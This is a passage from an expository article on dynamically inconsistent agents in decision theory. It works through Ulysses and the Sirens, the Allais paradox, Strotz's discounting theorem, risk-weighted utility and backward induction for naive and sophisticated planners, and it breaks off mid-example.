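# Dynamically inconsistent agents and the plans they can carry out

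## Decision trees, plans and expected utility

A dynamically inconsistent agent makes a plan and later prefers not to follow it, although nothing unexpected has happened. For example, someone might resolve on Sunday to start exercising on Monday, but on Monday prefer to start on Tuesday. Economists and philosophers study such agents in the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with decisions made over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the general problem is that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The subject also bears on how anyone should choose under uncertainty. Under the standard theory, agents should maximise expected utility, and a well-known argument for this theory depends on what agents do in problems with several steps.

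### Ulysses and the Sirens

The stock example comes from Homer. Ulysses, or Odysseus, has to sail home to Ithaca past an island where the Sirens sing so sweetly that sailors who hear them never leave. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, he makes at most two choices:

```
Before sailing
 ├─ have the crew tie him to the mast ──> home, humiliated
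 └─ sail free ──> hears the song
                   ├─ stay ─────────────> on the island for good
                   └─ sail on ──────────> home, not humiliated
```

The tree allows three plans: go home tied to the mast, sail free and stay on the island, or sail free and go home. Before he leaves, Ulysses ranks sailing free and going home first, going home tied to the mast second, and staying on the island last. Once he hears the Sirens' song, he will prefer staying to going home. He knows this in advance, so he has himself tied to the mast despite the humiliation.

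Homer's own story has more branches. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) draws it as four trees, which grow as Circe gives her advice. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route near the island and a long detour. They died in the Sirens' meadow because their tree lacked the branch on which they stayed there. Circe tells Ulysses about that branch and adds better ones, on which he stops everyone's ears with wax, or stops only the crew's ears and has them bind him. Even with the whole tree in front of him, Ulysses cannot count on himself to take the path he likes best, which is why economists since Robert Strotz in the 1950s have used him to illustrate changing tastes.

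### Trees, plans and tables

At a choice node of a decision tree, the agent picks one of several actions. At a chance node, something outside the agent's control, such as a coin toss or the weather, determines what happens. Every path ends in an outcome. The continuation from a node is the part of the tree that remains when the agent gets there. Hammond obtains it by deleting every node except that one and those that come after it. When Ulysses hears the song, his continuation has only two branches, stay and sail on, and no longer includes the option of being tied to the mast.

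A plan says what to do at every choice node that the agent could reach while following it. Chance makes plans longer, as an example from Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, brings out. A student has an exam in two days, and it will be either easy or hard. She can study from the start, play for a day and then study, or play on both days. Two days of study bring an extra reward only if the exam is hard, and a complete lack of study costs her only if it is hard. Let each day of play be worth 2 units to her, the reward 5 and the penalty 3, figures that fit the conditions Halpern and Leung impose. If she learns after the first day which kind of exam is coming, as she does in one of their variants, a plan that begins with play has to say what she will do in either event. That makes five plans in all:

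| Plan | Exam easy | Exam hard |
|---|---|---|
| Study from the start | 0 | 5 |
| Play, then study whatever she learns | 2 | 2 |
| Play, then play whatever she learns | 4 | 1 |
| Play, then study only if the exam is hard | 4 | 2 |
| Play, then study only if the exam is easy | 2 | 1 |

A plan therefore covers more than the path the agent ends up taking. If the exam turns out hard, the student never acts on her instruction for an easy one, but that instruction is still part of her plan. Halpern and Leung also require a plan to prescribe the same action at any two nodes the agent cannot tell apart.

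The table shows how a sequential decision problem can be reduced to a static one. A plan and a state of the world together determine a single path through the tree, so each plan is a function from states to outcomes, and the agent can compare plans as it would compare bets. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses the same construction and notes that it also works for continuations, since the part of a plan that remains at a later node is a function defined only on the events still possible there.

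However, rewriting the tree as a table leaves out the order of the choices and what the agent will want when it makes the later ones. Ulysses's table has three rows, and "sail free, then go home" ranks highest, as if he could pick it. An agent chooses naively if it chooses from such a table without asking whether it will keep to the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different table for a Ulysses who does ask. It has two rows, being tied to the mast and sailing free, and it treats his later preference as a fact about the world, with probability 1 that he will choose the Sirens. In this table, sailing free leads to life on the island, so being tied to the mast ranks higher. Both tables come from the same tree and differ only in the prediction about Ulysses's later choice.

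Expected utility theory in its basic form has the same gap. Siniscalchi (2011) points out that it concerns preferences over functions from states to prizes, which do not represent time. Applying it to a tree requires an assumption about the agent's preferences at later decision points. The usual assumption is Bayesian updating, which means that the agent's later beliefs are its original probabilities conditional on what it has learned since.

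Analysing a decision problem as a tree and as a table of plans sometimes gives the same answer. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) identifies the condition under which this happens, for a single agent with almost any rule of choice. Roughly, if the plans the agent selects for the whole tree lead to some continuation, the parts of those plans that cover it must be exactly what the agent would select if that continuation were the entire problem. Ulysses violates this condition at the node where he hears the song.

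### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Most philosophers use "prefer" to mean judging one gamble more desirable than another, and this judgement is supposed to explain what the agent chooses. Some economists use "preference" to mean only the disposition to choose. An agent can hardly act against its preferences in this second sense, so the difference matters for any proposal that it should sometimes do so.

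Utilities put numbers on these judgements. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. To place Bangkok between them, look for the lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam that you find exactly as good as Bangkok. Suppose that it gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4. Its expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

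EU = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

Bangkok therefore has utility 3/4. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4 and your choices would be the same. If the units in the student's table are utilities, we can rank her plans by the same calculation. When the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard, her best plan is to play first and study only if the exam is hard, which has an expected utility of 3.

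In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified ranking gambles by this sum, starting from preferences alone. They proved that an agent's preferences over gambles fit some expected utility function if and only if they meet four conditions. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Most of the dispute about dynamic choice under uncertainty concerns the fourth condition, the independence axiom.

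The axiom says that a preference between two gambles does not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. In symbols, with ≽ for "is at least as good as":

if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every gamble C and every probability p.

Here pA + (1 − p)C is the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The rationale for the axiom is that C is common to both gambles, so it should not affect which one is preferred. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries can be reduced to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Applied to decision trees, this assumption becomes the principle of reduction, which states that plans are equally good if they give the same probabilities of the same outcomes, regardless of when their steps occur.

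In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described choices many people make that violate the independence axiom. One ticket is drawn from a hundred and determines the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First pair, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second pair, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second pair, riskier | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

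In the first pair of options, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair removes the shared 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, and many of the same people choose the 33% chance of $2,500 over the 34% chance of $2,400. The riskier option is worth $9 more on average in both pairs, so the averages cannot explain the switch.

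To see the conflict with the axiom, let A be $2,400 for certain, let B be a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of $2,500 and otherwise nothing, and let p be 0.34. Both pairs are then choices between 0.34A + 0.66C and 0.34B + 0.66C. The pairs differ only in C, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

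People can give a reason for choosing this way. In the first pair, even a small risk of getting nothing seems foolish when they could have $2,400 for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing anyway, so it seems reasonable to accept one more chance in a hundred of nothing for a better prize. Some theorists, including John Broome, suggest that the table misdescribes the outcomes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than merely getting nothing, and that once the description includes this difference, the choices no longer violate the axiom. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a similar redescription could excuse almost any violation of any theory. Others keep the original descriptions and give up the axiom. In Lara Buchak's theory, for example, the weight of an outcome in a gamble can depend on the gamble's other possible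 outcomes.

So far the agent chooses only once, and a ticket then determines the outcome. An agent with the Allais preferences can act on them without abandoning a plan, because it has no later choices to make. When the same gambles unfold in stages, whether the agent gets into difficulty depends on how it chooses at later nodes.

### Available and executable plans

A plan is available if the agent would be free to take each step on reaching it, whether or not it would choose to. All three of Ulysses' plans are available, since nobody would stop him from sailing on after the song. An available plan is executable if the agent would follow it at every node along the way. Going home tied to the mast is executable, because Ulysses has nothing left to decide once the crew has bound him. Sailing free and staying is also executable, because he would see it through if he set out on it, even though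 he dislikes the idea beforehand. Sailing free and going home is available but not executable, because he would choose to stay once he heard the song.

Terms vary a good deal between authors. Halpern and Leung call the plans that an agent can carry out "achievable". Jaffray calls the wider class "feasible" and keeps "available" for roughly the plans that are executable in the sense just given. He distinguishes the two because at any node the agent can enforce only the first step of a plan, while what he calls its future selves control the later steps.

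*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an everyday example. At the start of a coffee break, someone would rather watch one episode of a television series than none, and none rather than two, because two would leave the day's work undone. After the first episode, the viewer prefers to watch a second, but later the original ranking returns. The viewer could watch one episode and stop, but would not follow that plan. A viewer who is sure of this can choose only between no episodes and two, and so watches none, despite ranking one episode above none at every moment.

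Both cases show dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between the plan an agent prefers at the start and what it prefers at a later node that the plan covers. Hammond observes that someone who looks only at what the agent does at each node, and treats each node as a new beginning, will never find an inconsistency, because there is no earlier plan to compare with the act.

Which plans can an agent carry out, given what it will want later? Is it irrational if it cannot carry out the plan it likes best? It is hard to fault Ulysses for having himself tied to the mast, given what he knows about himself. Still, some philosophers hold that he is rational only when he makes that choice and not over the voyage as a whole, because he endures humiliation for something he could have had without it if he had been able to sail on untied.

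## What makes an agent depart from its own plan

Ulysses would abandon his plan because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. An agent's wants can also change merely because time passes, and some agents abandon their plans even though their tastes stay the same. A definition of dynamic inconsistency has to cover all these cases without covering every change of mind.

### What counts as dynamic inconsistency

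Suppose an agent adopts a plan it likes at least as much as any other available plan, and following the plan can take it to a later choice node. The agent is dynamically inconsistent at that node if, once there, it strictly prefers some other course to the rest of its plan. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, adds that the departure must not result from new information or an involuntary error.

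Some economists define consistency more strictly. In *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) require that if two prospects differ only from a certain node onwards, and the agent likes the first at least as much as the second beforehand, it still does so at that node. An agent can fail this test without ever abandoning a plan, because it might never choose either prospect. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, uses "dynamic consistency" for a much weaker condition on acts alone, which even someone who drops every plan can meet.

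New information excuses an agent for departing from her plan only if her decision tree did not allow for it. Take the student who plans to play on the first day and then study only if the exam is hard. If she learns that it is easy and plays again, she is following her plan. If the university cancels the exam, which her tree did not allow for, she can drop the plan without being inconsistent. People often don't distinguish these cases in everyday speech. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, notes that a rational consumer whose circumstances vary at random changes her spending plans in every period, and therefore studies inconsistency in a model without such shocks. If the consumer's plan covered every contingency, she would change her spending without changing her plan.

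A change of taste counts as dynamic inconsistency only if the agent could have seen it coming. Someone who moves abroad for two years and unexpectedly falls in love with the place has discovered something new. In contrast, Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes a man who drops yesterday's plan "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way". The agent need not have foreseen the change, since a naive agent overlooks it, but the change must be part of the problem as described. The early sailors in Hammond's version of the Sirens story fail this condition, because their decision tree lacked the branch on which they died. Hammond recommends that agents with incomplete trees add to them after each decision and then choose again, so that any revised plan reflects a better understanding of the problem.

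An agent whose preferences run in a circle can depart from its plan even if those preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that sends an electric current through his body at any setting from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one up. He also prefers 0 to 1000, which is agony. If he plans to stop at 15, he will want to go on to 16 when he gets there, just as he preferred 16 to 15 at the outset. He never had a best plan, because for every stopping point there is another that he likes better.

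An agent can also end up with something it likes less than what it gave up without being dynamically inconsistent. In an example of John Broome's, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better than the other, and that they are not equally good. Abraham may then set out for the mountain, and he may turn back at the foot of it. Turning back at that point is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Dynamic inconsistency would require him to prefer turning back to going on once he is there, but his preferences only permit him to turn back.

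### Discounting by distance in time

Strotz's agent has to decide how to spread its consumption over a period that runs from date 0 to date T. Write C(t) for consumption at date t and u[C(t), t] for the utility it yields at that date. At the present date τ, the agent values a whole path of consumption by the integral

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt.

The weight λ depends only on how far date t is from the present, and Strotz sets λ(0) = 1. The utility u can also depend on the calendar date. For example, you might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is your birthday, which is as good a reason in June as in August. If you care more about the champagne as the day approaches, the change comes from λ.

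Now suppose that the agent has a fixed stock to consume, with no interest, and that additional consumption at any date brings less and less utility. At date 0, its best plan equalises the weighted marginal utility of consumption across dates, because otherwise it could gain by moving a little consumption from one date to another. With u_C(t) for marginal utility at date t, this means that

λ(t) u_C(t) = constant.

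Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to t gives

λ′(t)/λ(t) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t).

The left side is the rate at which the weight changes with distance, and the right side is the rate at which marginal utility falls along the planned path. At a later date τ, the agent plans again with whatever remains of the stock. The same reasoning applies, except that the weights now start from τ:

λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ) = −u_C′(t)/u_C(t), for t ≥ τ.

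If the agent is to confirm its original plan, the same path must satisfy both equations. Their right sides are then identical, so their left sides must be equal too:

λ′(t)/λ(t) = λ′(t − τ)/λ(t − τ).

This has to hold for every τ from 0 to t. Setting τ = t turns the right side into λ′(0)/λ(0), which is a fixed number. Call it ln k. The weight therefore changes at a constant proportional rate, and since λ(0) = 1, the only solution is

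λ(t) = kᵗ.

This is exponential discounting, in which each additional day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Conversely, if λ(t − τ) = k^(t−τ), then the value of any path at date τ is k^(−τ) times its value at date 0. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent confirms its plan whatever its budget. Strotz shows that the result also holds when u depends on past or expected consumption, and under more complicated constraints, as long as moving the present date forward only shifts the weights.

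Under other weights, an agent can depart from its own plan. For example, suppose an agent gives immediate rewards their full value and all later rewards half their value. It can take a reward of 6 on day 1 or wait for a reward of 10 on day 2. On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so they are worth 3 and 5, and the agent plans to wait for the 10. On day 1 the smaller reward is immediate and worth 6, while the larger one is still worth 5, so the agent takes the 6.

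Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every day of delay values the two rewards at 3 and 2.5 on day 0, and at 6 and 5 on day 1. It discounts the future more steeply than the first agent, but it plans to take the 6 and does so. The first agent does not abandon every plan either. It would wait for any day-2 reward above 12 and would never plan to wait for one below 6, so its plan fails only when the later reward is between 6 and 12.

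The same weights also make an agent depart from a spending plan. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reproduces an example by the economist Robert Pollak in which utility is the logarithm of consumption. The marginal utility of consuming C is then 1/C, so the agent divides its money in proportion to the weights. On day 0 it has $120 for three days and the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so it plans to spend $60, $30 and $30. On day 1 it has $60 left, but the weights on the two remaining days are now 1 and ½, so it spends $40 instead of the planned $30 and leaves $20 for the last day.

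In these examples the weight drops once, immediately after the present. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula instead, in which a reward A at a delay of d days has the value A/(K + αd), with constants K and α. If both constants are 1, a reward of 6 that is ten days away is worth 6/11, or about 0.55, and a reward of 10 that arrives two days later is worth 10/13, or about 0.77. When the smaller reward is two days away, each is worth 2, and after that the smaller one is worth more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the two value curves crossing as the earlier reward comes near. An agent can also depart from its plan by waiting longer than planned. Strotz remarks that someone whose weights rose just after the present would save up for a purchase and keep postponing it.

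Economists often cite Strotz's result as if it ruled out every kind of discounting except the exponential one. It does so only because the weights depend on distance from the present and on nothing else. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Stationarity:** at any given time, moving two dated payments by the same amount does not change which one the agent prefers.
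- **Time invariance:** the agent's preferences stay the same relative to the present, whatever the date.
- **Time consistency:** the agent's preference between two dated payments does not depend on when it considers them.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. In the example with 6 and 10, the agent on day 0 prefers 6 that day to 10 on day 1, but prefers 10 on day 2 to 6 on day 1. These preferences violate stationarity, but they do not conflict, and the agent holds both on day 0. We can predict a reversal on day 1 only if we assume time invariance, which means that the agent will then compare rewards "today" and "tomorrow" as it does on day 0.

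Without time invariance, an agent can discount non-exponentially and still keep its plans. Drouhin proves that, when total utility is a sum over dates, an agent keeps its plans if and only if the utility of consumption can be split into one factor for the date of decision and another for the date of consumption. Suppose that someone aged t gives consumption at age s a weight of t/s. At 20, the weights on ages 40 and 60 are 1/2 and 1/3. At 30, they are 3/4 and 1/2. Both weights have risen, but age 40 still counts one and a half times as much as age 60, so the person has no reason to revise how much to spend at each age. An agent that weights each future age by its chance of being alive then also keeps its plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. If he is right, non-exponential discounting is a defect only when it leads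 the agent to revise its earlier plans, and Strotz's theorem shows that this will happen when the weights depend only on how far away each date is.

### Foreseen changes of taste

In Strotz's model, the agent's preferences reverse as time passes, whatever the agent does, while in Hammond's 1976 example of the "potential addict", the agent's own action causes the reversal. Someone considering an addictive drug would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is addiction. Once they start, however, they become addicted and prefer continuing to stopping. A naive agent starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and ends up with the outcome it ranked last. An agent that foresees the change knows that it would not stop in time, so it chooses between addiction and abstinence.

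The tree has the same shape as the one Ulysses faces. Hammond also applies it to a teenager deciding whether to start smoking, and to anyone else whose choice may alter their tastes. In Lotito's account, the 1976 paper set aside whether tastes change through the agent's own choices or for outside reasons. The conflict between plan and action depends only on the ranking of two outcomes reversing between the first node and the second.

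The cause of the reversal affects what the agent can do about it. The potential addict can prevent it by never starting, whereas the agent that halves all future rewards will reach day 1 with changed preferences even if it does nothing. The discounting agent still applies the same rule, "full weight now, half weight later", but "now" refers to a later day, while the addict comes to rank the same two outcomes by a different standard.

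The example works only if the addict's preference really changes. Many people who cannot give up smoking say, even while smoking, that they would rather stop. If a preference is a judgement, these people still have their original preference and fail to act on it. This is weakness of will, which the definition above does not cover. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, theirs has reversed along with their behaviour. Hammond removes the ambiguity by stipulating the rankings at each node. He then treats the person before and after the change as two players in a game, with different tastes. Strotz goes further and calls the individual over time "an infinity of individuals".

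### Preferences that violate independence

Plans can also break down when the agent's tastes stay the same. Howard Raiffa showed this in 1968 using the Allais choices. Suppose the agent learns in two steps which ticket it has drawn. First it finds out whether the ticket is among numbers 35 to 100, and if so it receives the prize for those tickets. Otherwise it chooses between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. An agent with the Allais preferences plans to take the certain $2,400 if tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400, but plans to gamble if they pay nothing. Once it learns that its ticket is one of the first 34, however, it faces the same choice in both versions. If it considers only what lies ahead, and is not indifferent, it will choose the same option both times and therefore abandon one of its plans.

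To find out which plan fails, we need a definite theory of how the agent values gambles. Lara Buchak's theory supplies one. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the risk function r of that improvement's probability. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its size, so the agent is cautious even if each additional dollar is worth the same to it.

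Let an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars face this tree:

```
Toss a fair coin
 ├─ heads ──> $420
 └─ tails ──> choose
               ├─ safe ────> $300
               └─ gamble ──> 80% chance of $420, otherwise nothing
```

Before the toss, the plan to play safe guarantees $300 and offers a 50% chance of $120 more. Its value is 300 + 0.5² × 120 = 330. The plan to gamble offers $420 with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and otherwise nothing. Its value is 0.9² × 420 = 340.2, so the agent plans to gamble. If the coin lands tails, the safe option is worth 300 and the gamble is worth only 0.8² × 420 = 268.8, so the agent takes the $300 instead.

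Changing the prize for heads shows that these preferences violate the independence axiom. If heads pays nothing, the safe plan becomes a 50% chance of $300, worth 0.5² × 300 = 75, and the gamble plan becomes a 40% chance of $420, worth 0.4² × 420 = 67.2. The two plans still differ only in what happens after tails, but changing the prize they share for heads has reversed the agent's ranking of them.

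| | Safe | Gamble | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, heads pays $420 | 330 | 340.2 | Gamble |
| Before the toss, heads pays $0 | 75 | 67.2 | Safe |
| After tails | 300 | 268.8 | Safe |

The reversal results from the shape of the risk function, p². After tails, gambling instead of playing safe raises the chance of winning $420 from 0% to 80%, which increases the risk weight by 0.64. Before the toss, gambling raises that chance from 50% to 90%. This increase is half as large, but the weight still rises by 0.56 because p² is steeper at high probabilities. The possible $420 from heads therefore makes the gamble look better before the toss than after tails.

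The calculation assumes two principles, reduction and separability. By reduction, the agent values the gamble plan before the toss as a single lottery with a 90% chance of $420. By separability, its choice at a node depends only on what can still happen, so after tails it ignores the $420 it might have won. An agent that rejected either principle could value one of the two plans differently and might not reverse its choice.

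An expected utility maximiser satisfies both principles and never reverses. Before the toss, it values any plan at half the utility of the heads prize plus half the expected utility of what it will do after tails. The heads prize is the same for both plans, so it prefers the plan with the higher expected utility after tails. If utility equals dollars, the expected utility of gambling is 378 before the toss and 336 after tails, compared with 360 and 300 for playing safe.

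Exponential discounters and expected utility maximisers keep their plans for similar reasons. An exponential discounter's later values are its earlier values multiplied by a constant, and an expected utility maximiser's later values differ from its earlier ones only by a constant multiple and an added constant, so both agents continue to rank the options in the same order. For all the inconsistent agents, no such rescaling turns the earlier values into the later ones. Their preferences about how to continue differ between the start and the later node, even though the original tree included everything that happened in between.

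Unlike the other agents, the agent with the coin has kept the same tastes. Its utility for money and its risk function are the same after tails as before the toss, and it would value any given gamble the same way. The toss has only ruled out heads. With the addict, we can ask whether the earlier or the later tastes deserve more respect, and many people would side with the earlier ones. That question doesn't apply to the coin example, because the same tastes support gambling before the toss and playing safe after it. It would also be odd to accuse someone who takes a certain $300 of giving in to temptation.

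Whether such an agent abandons a plan also depends on what it is offered. In the coin example, the conflict arises only if the safe option pays between $268.80 and $313.60. Below that range the agent plans to gamble and does so, and above it the agent plans to play safe and does so. Kubler and colleagues derive a similar condition for investors who choose how much to consume and which assets to hold. Their investor's attitude to risk is independent of its willingness to shift consumption between dates. The investor values a plan by replacing each future period's uncertain consumption with the sure amount it finds equally good, then adding up the exponentially discounted utilities of these amounts.

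In general, this investor is dynamically inconsistent. In period 1, the sure amount that stands in for period 3 reflects every branch of the tree, but by period 2 it reflects only the branches that remain. Kubler and colleagues prove that, for standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the investor keeps to its plan if and only if its best portfolio offers the same risk-adjusted return at every node of a given period. Returns that have the same probability distribution at every node in a period meet this condition, even if the distribution differs between periods. When returns do not meet it, the welfare loss can be small. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 10, being unable to carry out the original plan reduced the investor's welfare by about 1% when it was moderately willing to shift consumption between dates, and by about 4% when it was much more willing.

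## Choosing the best plan one will actually follow

An agent that will abandon its favourite plan may or may not predict this. A naive agent picks the available plan it likes best, takes the first step, and chooses again at the next node with the preferences it has by then. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and rejects any plan it would not follow through. Strotz called this "consistent planning", and described the agent's problem as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The two agents can have the same preferences at every node and differ only in what they expect themselves to do later.

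Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, compare both with a precommitted agent, which carries out whatever plan it liked best at the start. The naive agent starts with the same plan but can end up doing the opposite. For example, a gambler who gives probabilities the wrong weight may plan to keep betting while ahead and leave after losing, but once in the casino, leave when ahead and keep betting after losses.

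### Working backwards

Backward induction finds the executable plans by starting at the end of the tree:

1. Go to the choice nodes that have no other choice nodes after them. At each one, keep the option that the agent will like best when it gets there, and delete the others.
2. Move back to a choice node at which every later choice is now settled. Combine each action the agent could take there with the options that survived further on. The agent would carry out any of these combinations once it had taken the first action.
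3. If this node is not the start of the tree, keep the combination that the agent will like best when it gets there, delete the others, and return to step 2.
4. At the start of the tree, the surviving combinations are the executable plans. Choose the one that the agent likes best now.

For Ulysses, step 1 deletes "sail on" at the node where he hears the song, and at step 4 he chooses the mast.

In the example with a reward of 6 on day 1 or 10 on day 2, the agent gives all later rewards half weight, so on day 1 it takes the 6. Step 1 therefore removes the plan to wait. The only executable plan is to take the 6, which is worth 3 on day 0. Foresight does not help the agent here because it has nothing to decide on day 0. The naive agent also takes the 6, although it expected to wait.

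The coin example works the same way. After tails, the agent values the sure $300 at 300 and the gamble at 268.8, so step 1 deletes the gamble. Before the toss, the only executable plan is therefore to play safe after tails, which the agent values at 330. Suppose someone at that point offers the agent a sure $335 in place of the coin game. The naive agent refuses, because it expects to gamble after tails and values that plan at 340.2. But it will play safe after tails, so it has given up $335 for a plan it values at only 330. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the $335.

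### When foresight hurts

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe a case in which the naive agent does better. An agent can see one film in the next four weeks. The films get better every week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. As before, the agent gives later pleasures half weight.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going this week | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
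| Waiting, as the naive agent sees it | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |
| Waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | – |

The naive agent always expects to wait for the best film, which is worth 13, or 6.5 at half weight. That is more than the 3 and 5 it could have in weeks 1 and 2 but less than the 8 it can have in week 3, so it goes in week 3. The sophisticated agent knows that it would go in week 3 if it waited that long. In week 2 it would therefore choose between 5 now and 8 a week later, which counts as only 4, and it would go at once. In week 1 it foresees this, so it chooses between 3 now and 5 a week later, which counts as only 2.5, and it goes immediately.

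The plan to see the last film fails only in week 3, but an agent that foresees this has less reason to wait in week 2. Since it also foresees that it would go in week 2, it has less reason to wait in week 1, and so it goes then. Even by its own standards in week 1, the sophisticated agent does worse than the naive one, because it gets a film worth 3 when the naive agent's film, worth 8 in week 3, would count as 4. Its choice is still correct, because nothing it could do in week 1 would stop it from going in week 2. The naive agent waits past week 2 only because it wrongly believes that it will wait until week 4. Which plans an agent can carry out therefore depends on its beliefs about itself as well as its preferences.

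Experience can make a naive agent worse off. Hu and Zhou consider a naive agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and each time expects its later selves to do what they did in the previous round. They prove that if the dates run from 0 to T, the agent behaves like the sophisticated one after at most T − 1 rounds. The cinema case has four weeks, so T is 3, and it takes the full two rounds. Having seen itself go in week 3, the agent goes in week 2 the next time and in week 1 the time after that. As it predicts its own behavior more accurately, the value of the film it sees falls from 8 to 5 to 3.

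Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose an agent must do a chore once in four weeks, and the effort required is 3 in week 1, 5 in week 2, 8 in week 3 and 13 in week 4. The naive agent gives future effort half weight, so next week's effort always seems smaller than this week's. It keeps putting the chore off until week 4, when the effort is 13. The sophisticated agent uses the same weights but realises in week 2 that it would put the chore off again in week 3. Waiting would therefore mean an effort of 13 in week 4, which counts as 6.5 in week 2, so it does the chore in week 2 with an effort of 5.

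### Ties and missing best plans

Backward induction needs an extra rule when the agent will be indifferent between two later options. If the reward on day 2 is raised from 10 to 12, the agent values each reward at 6 on day 1, so step 1 does not determine which one to keep. On day 0, however, the agent strongly prefers waiting, which it values at 6, to taking the early reward, which it values at 3.

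*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) breaks such a tie using the agent's preferences at the preceding node. In effect, the agent can commit itself one step ahead, but only when its later self is indifferent. In the example, it waits for the 12. If the later reward were 11.99, it would take the 6, so the extra cent doubles what the agent can expect on day 0.

Siniscalchi keeps this rule separate from the assumption that the agent predicts its own choices correctly. Under nearly all the standard theories that depart from expected utility, combining the two would force the agent to obey a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom for events without given probabilities. Siniscalchi's theory would then exclude many of the agents it was meant to describe. With the separate rule, a finite tree always has at least one solution, provided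 that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If it has several, the agent finds them equally good.

When an agent can choose from a continuous range, there may be no best executable plan. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari discovered this in 1973, and *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a compact example. In it, an agent lives for four days, values each unit of consumption at 1, and gives later days half the weight of the current day.

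- On day 1 it picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8, and consumes 1 − g.
- On day 2 it either feasts, consuming 1, or holds back and consumes 0.4. If it holds back, it gets 1 on each of the last two days and has no more choices.
- If it feasted, then on day 3 it chooses between g at once and 1 on day 4.

Work backwards. On day 3, the agent takes g if g is above ½ and otherwise waits for the 1. On day 2, holding back is worth 0.4 + ½(1 + 1) = 1.4. If g is above ½, feasting is worth 1 + g/2, which is less than 1.4 for any g below 0.8, so the agent holds back. If g is ½ or less, feasting leads to the 1 on day 4 and is worth 1.5, so the agent feasts. On day 1, the value of choosing g is therefore

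- 1 − g + ½(0.4 + 1 + 1) = 2.2 − g, if g is above ½;
- 1 − g + ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 2 − g, if g is ½ or less.

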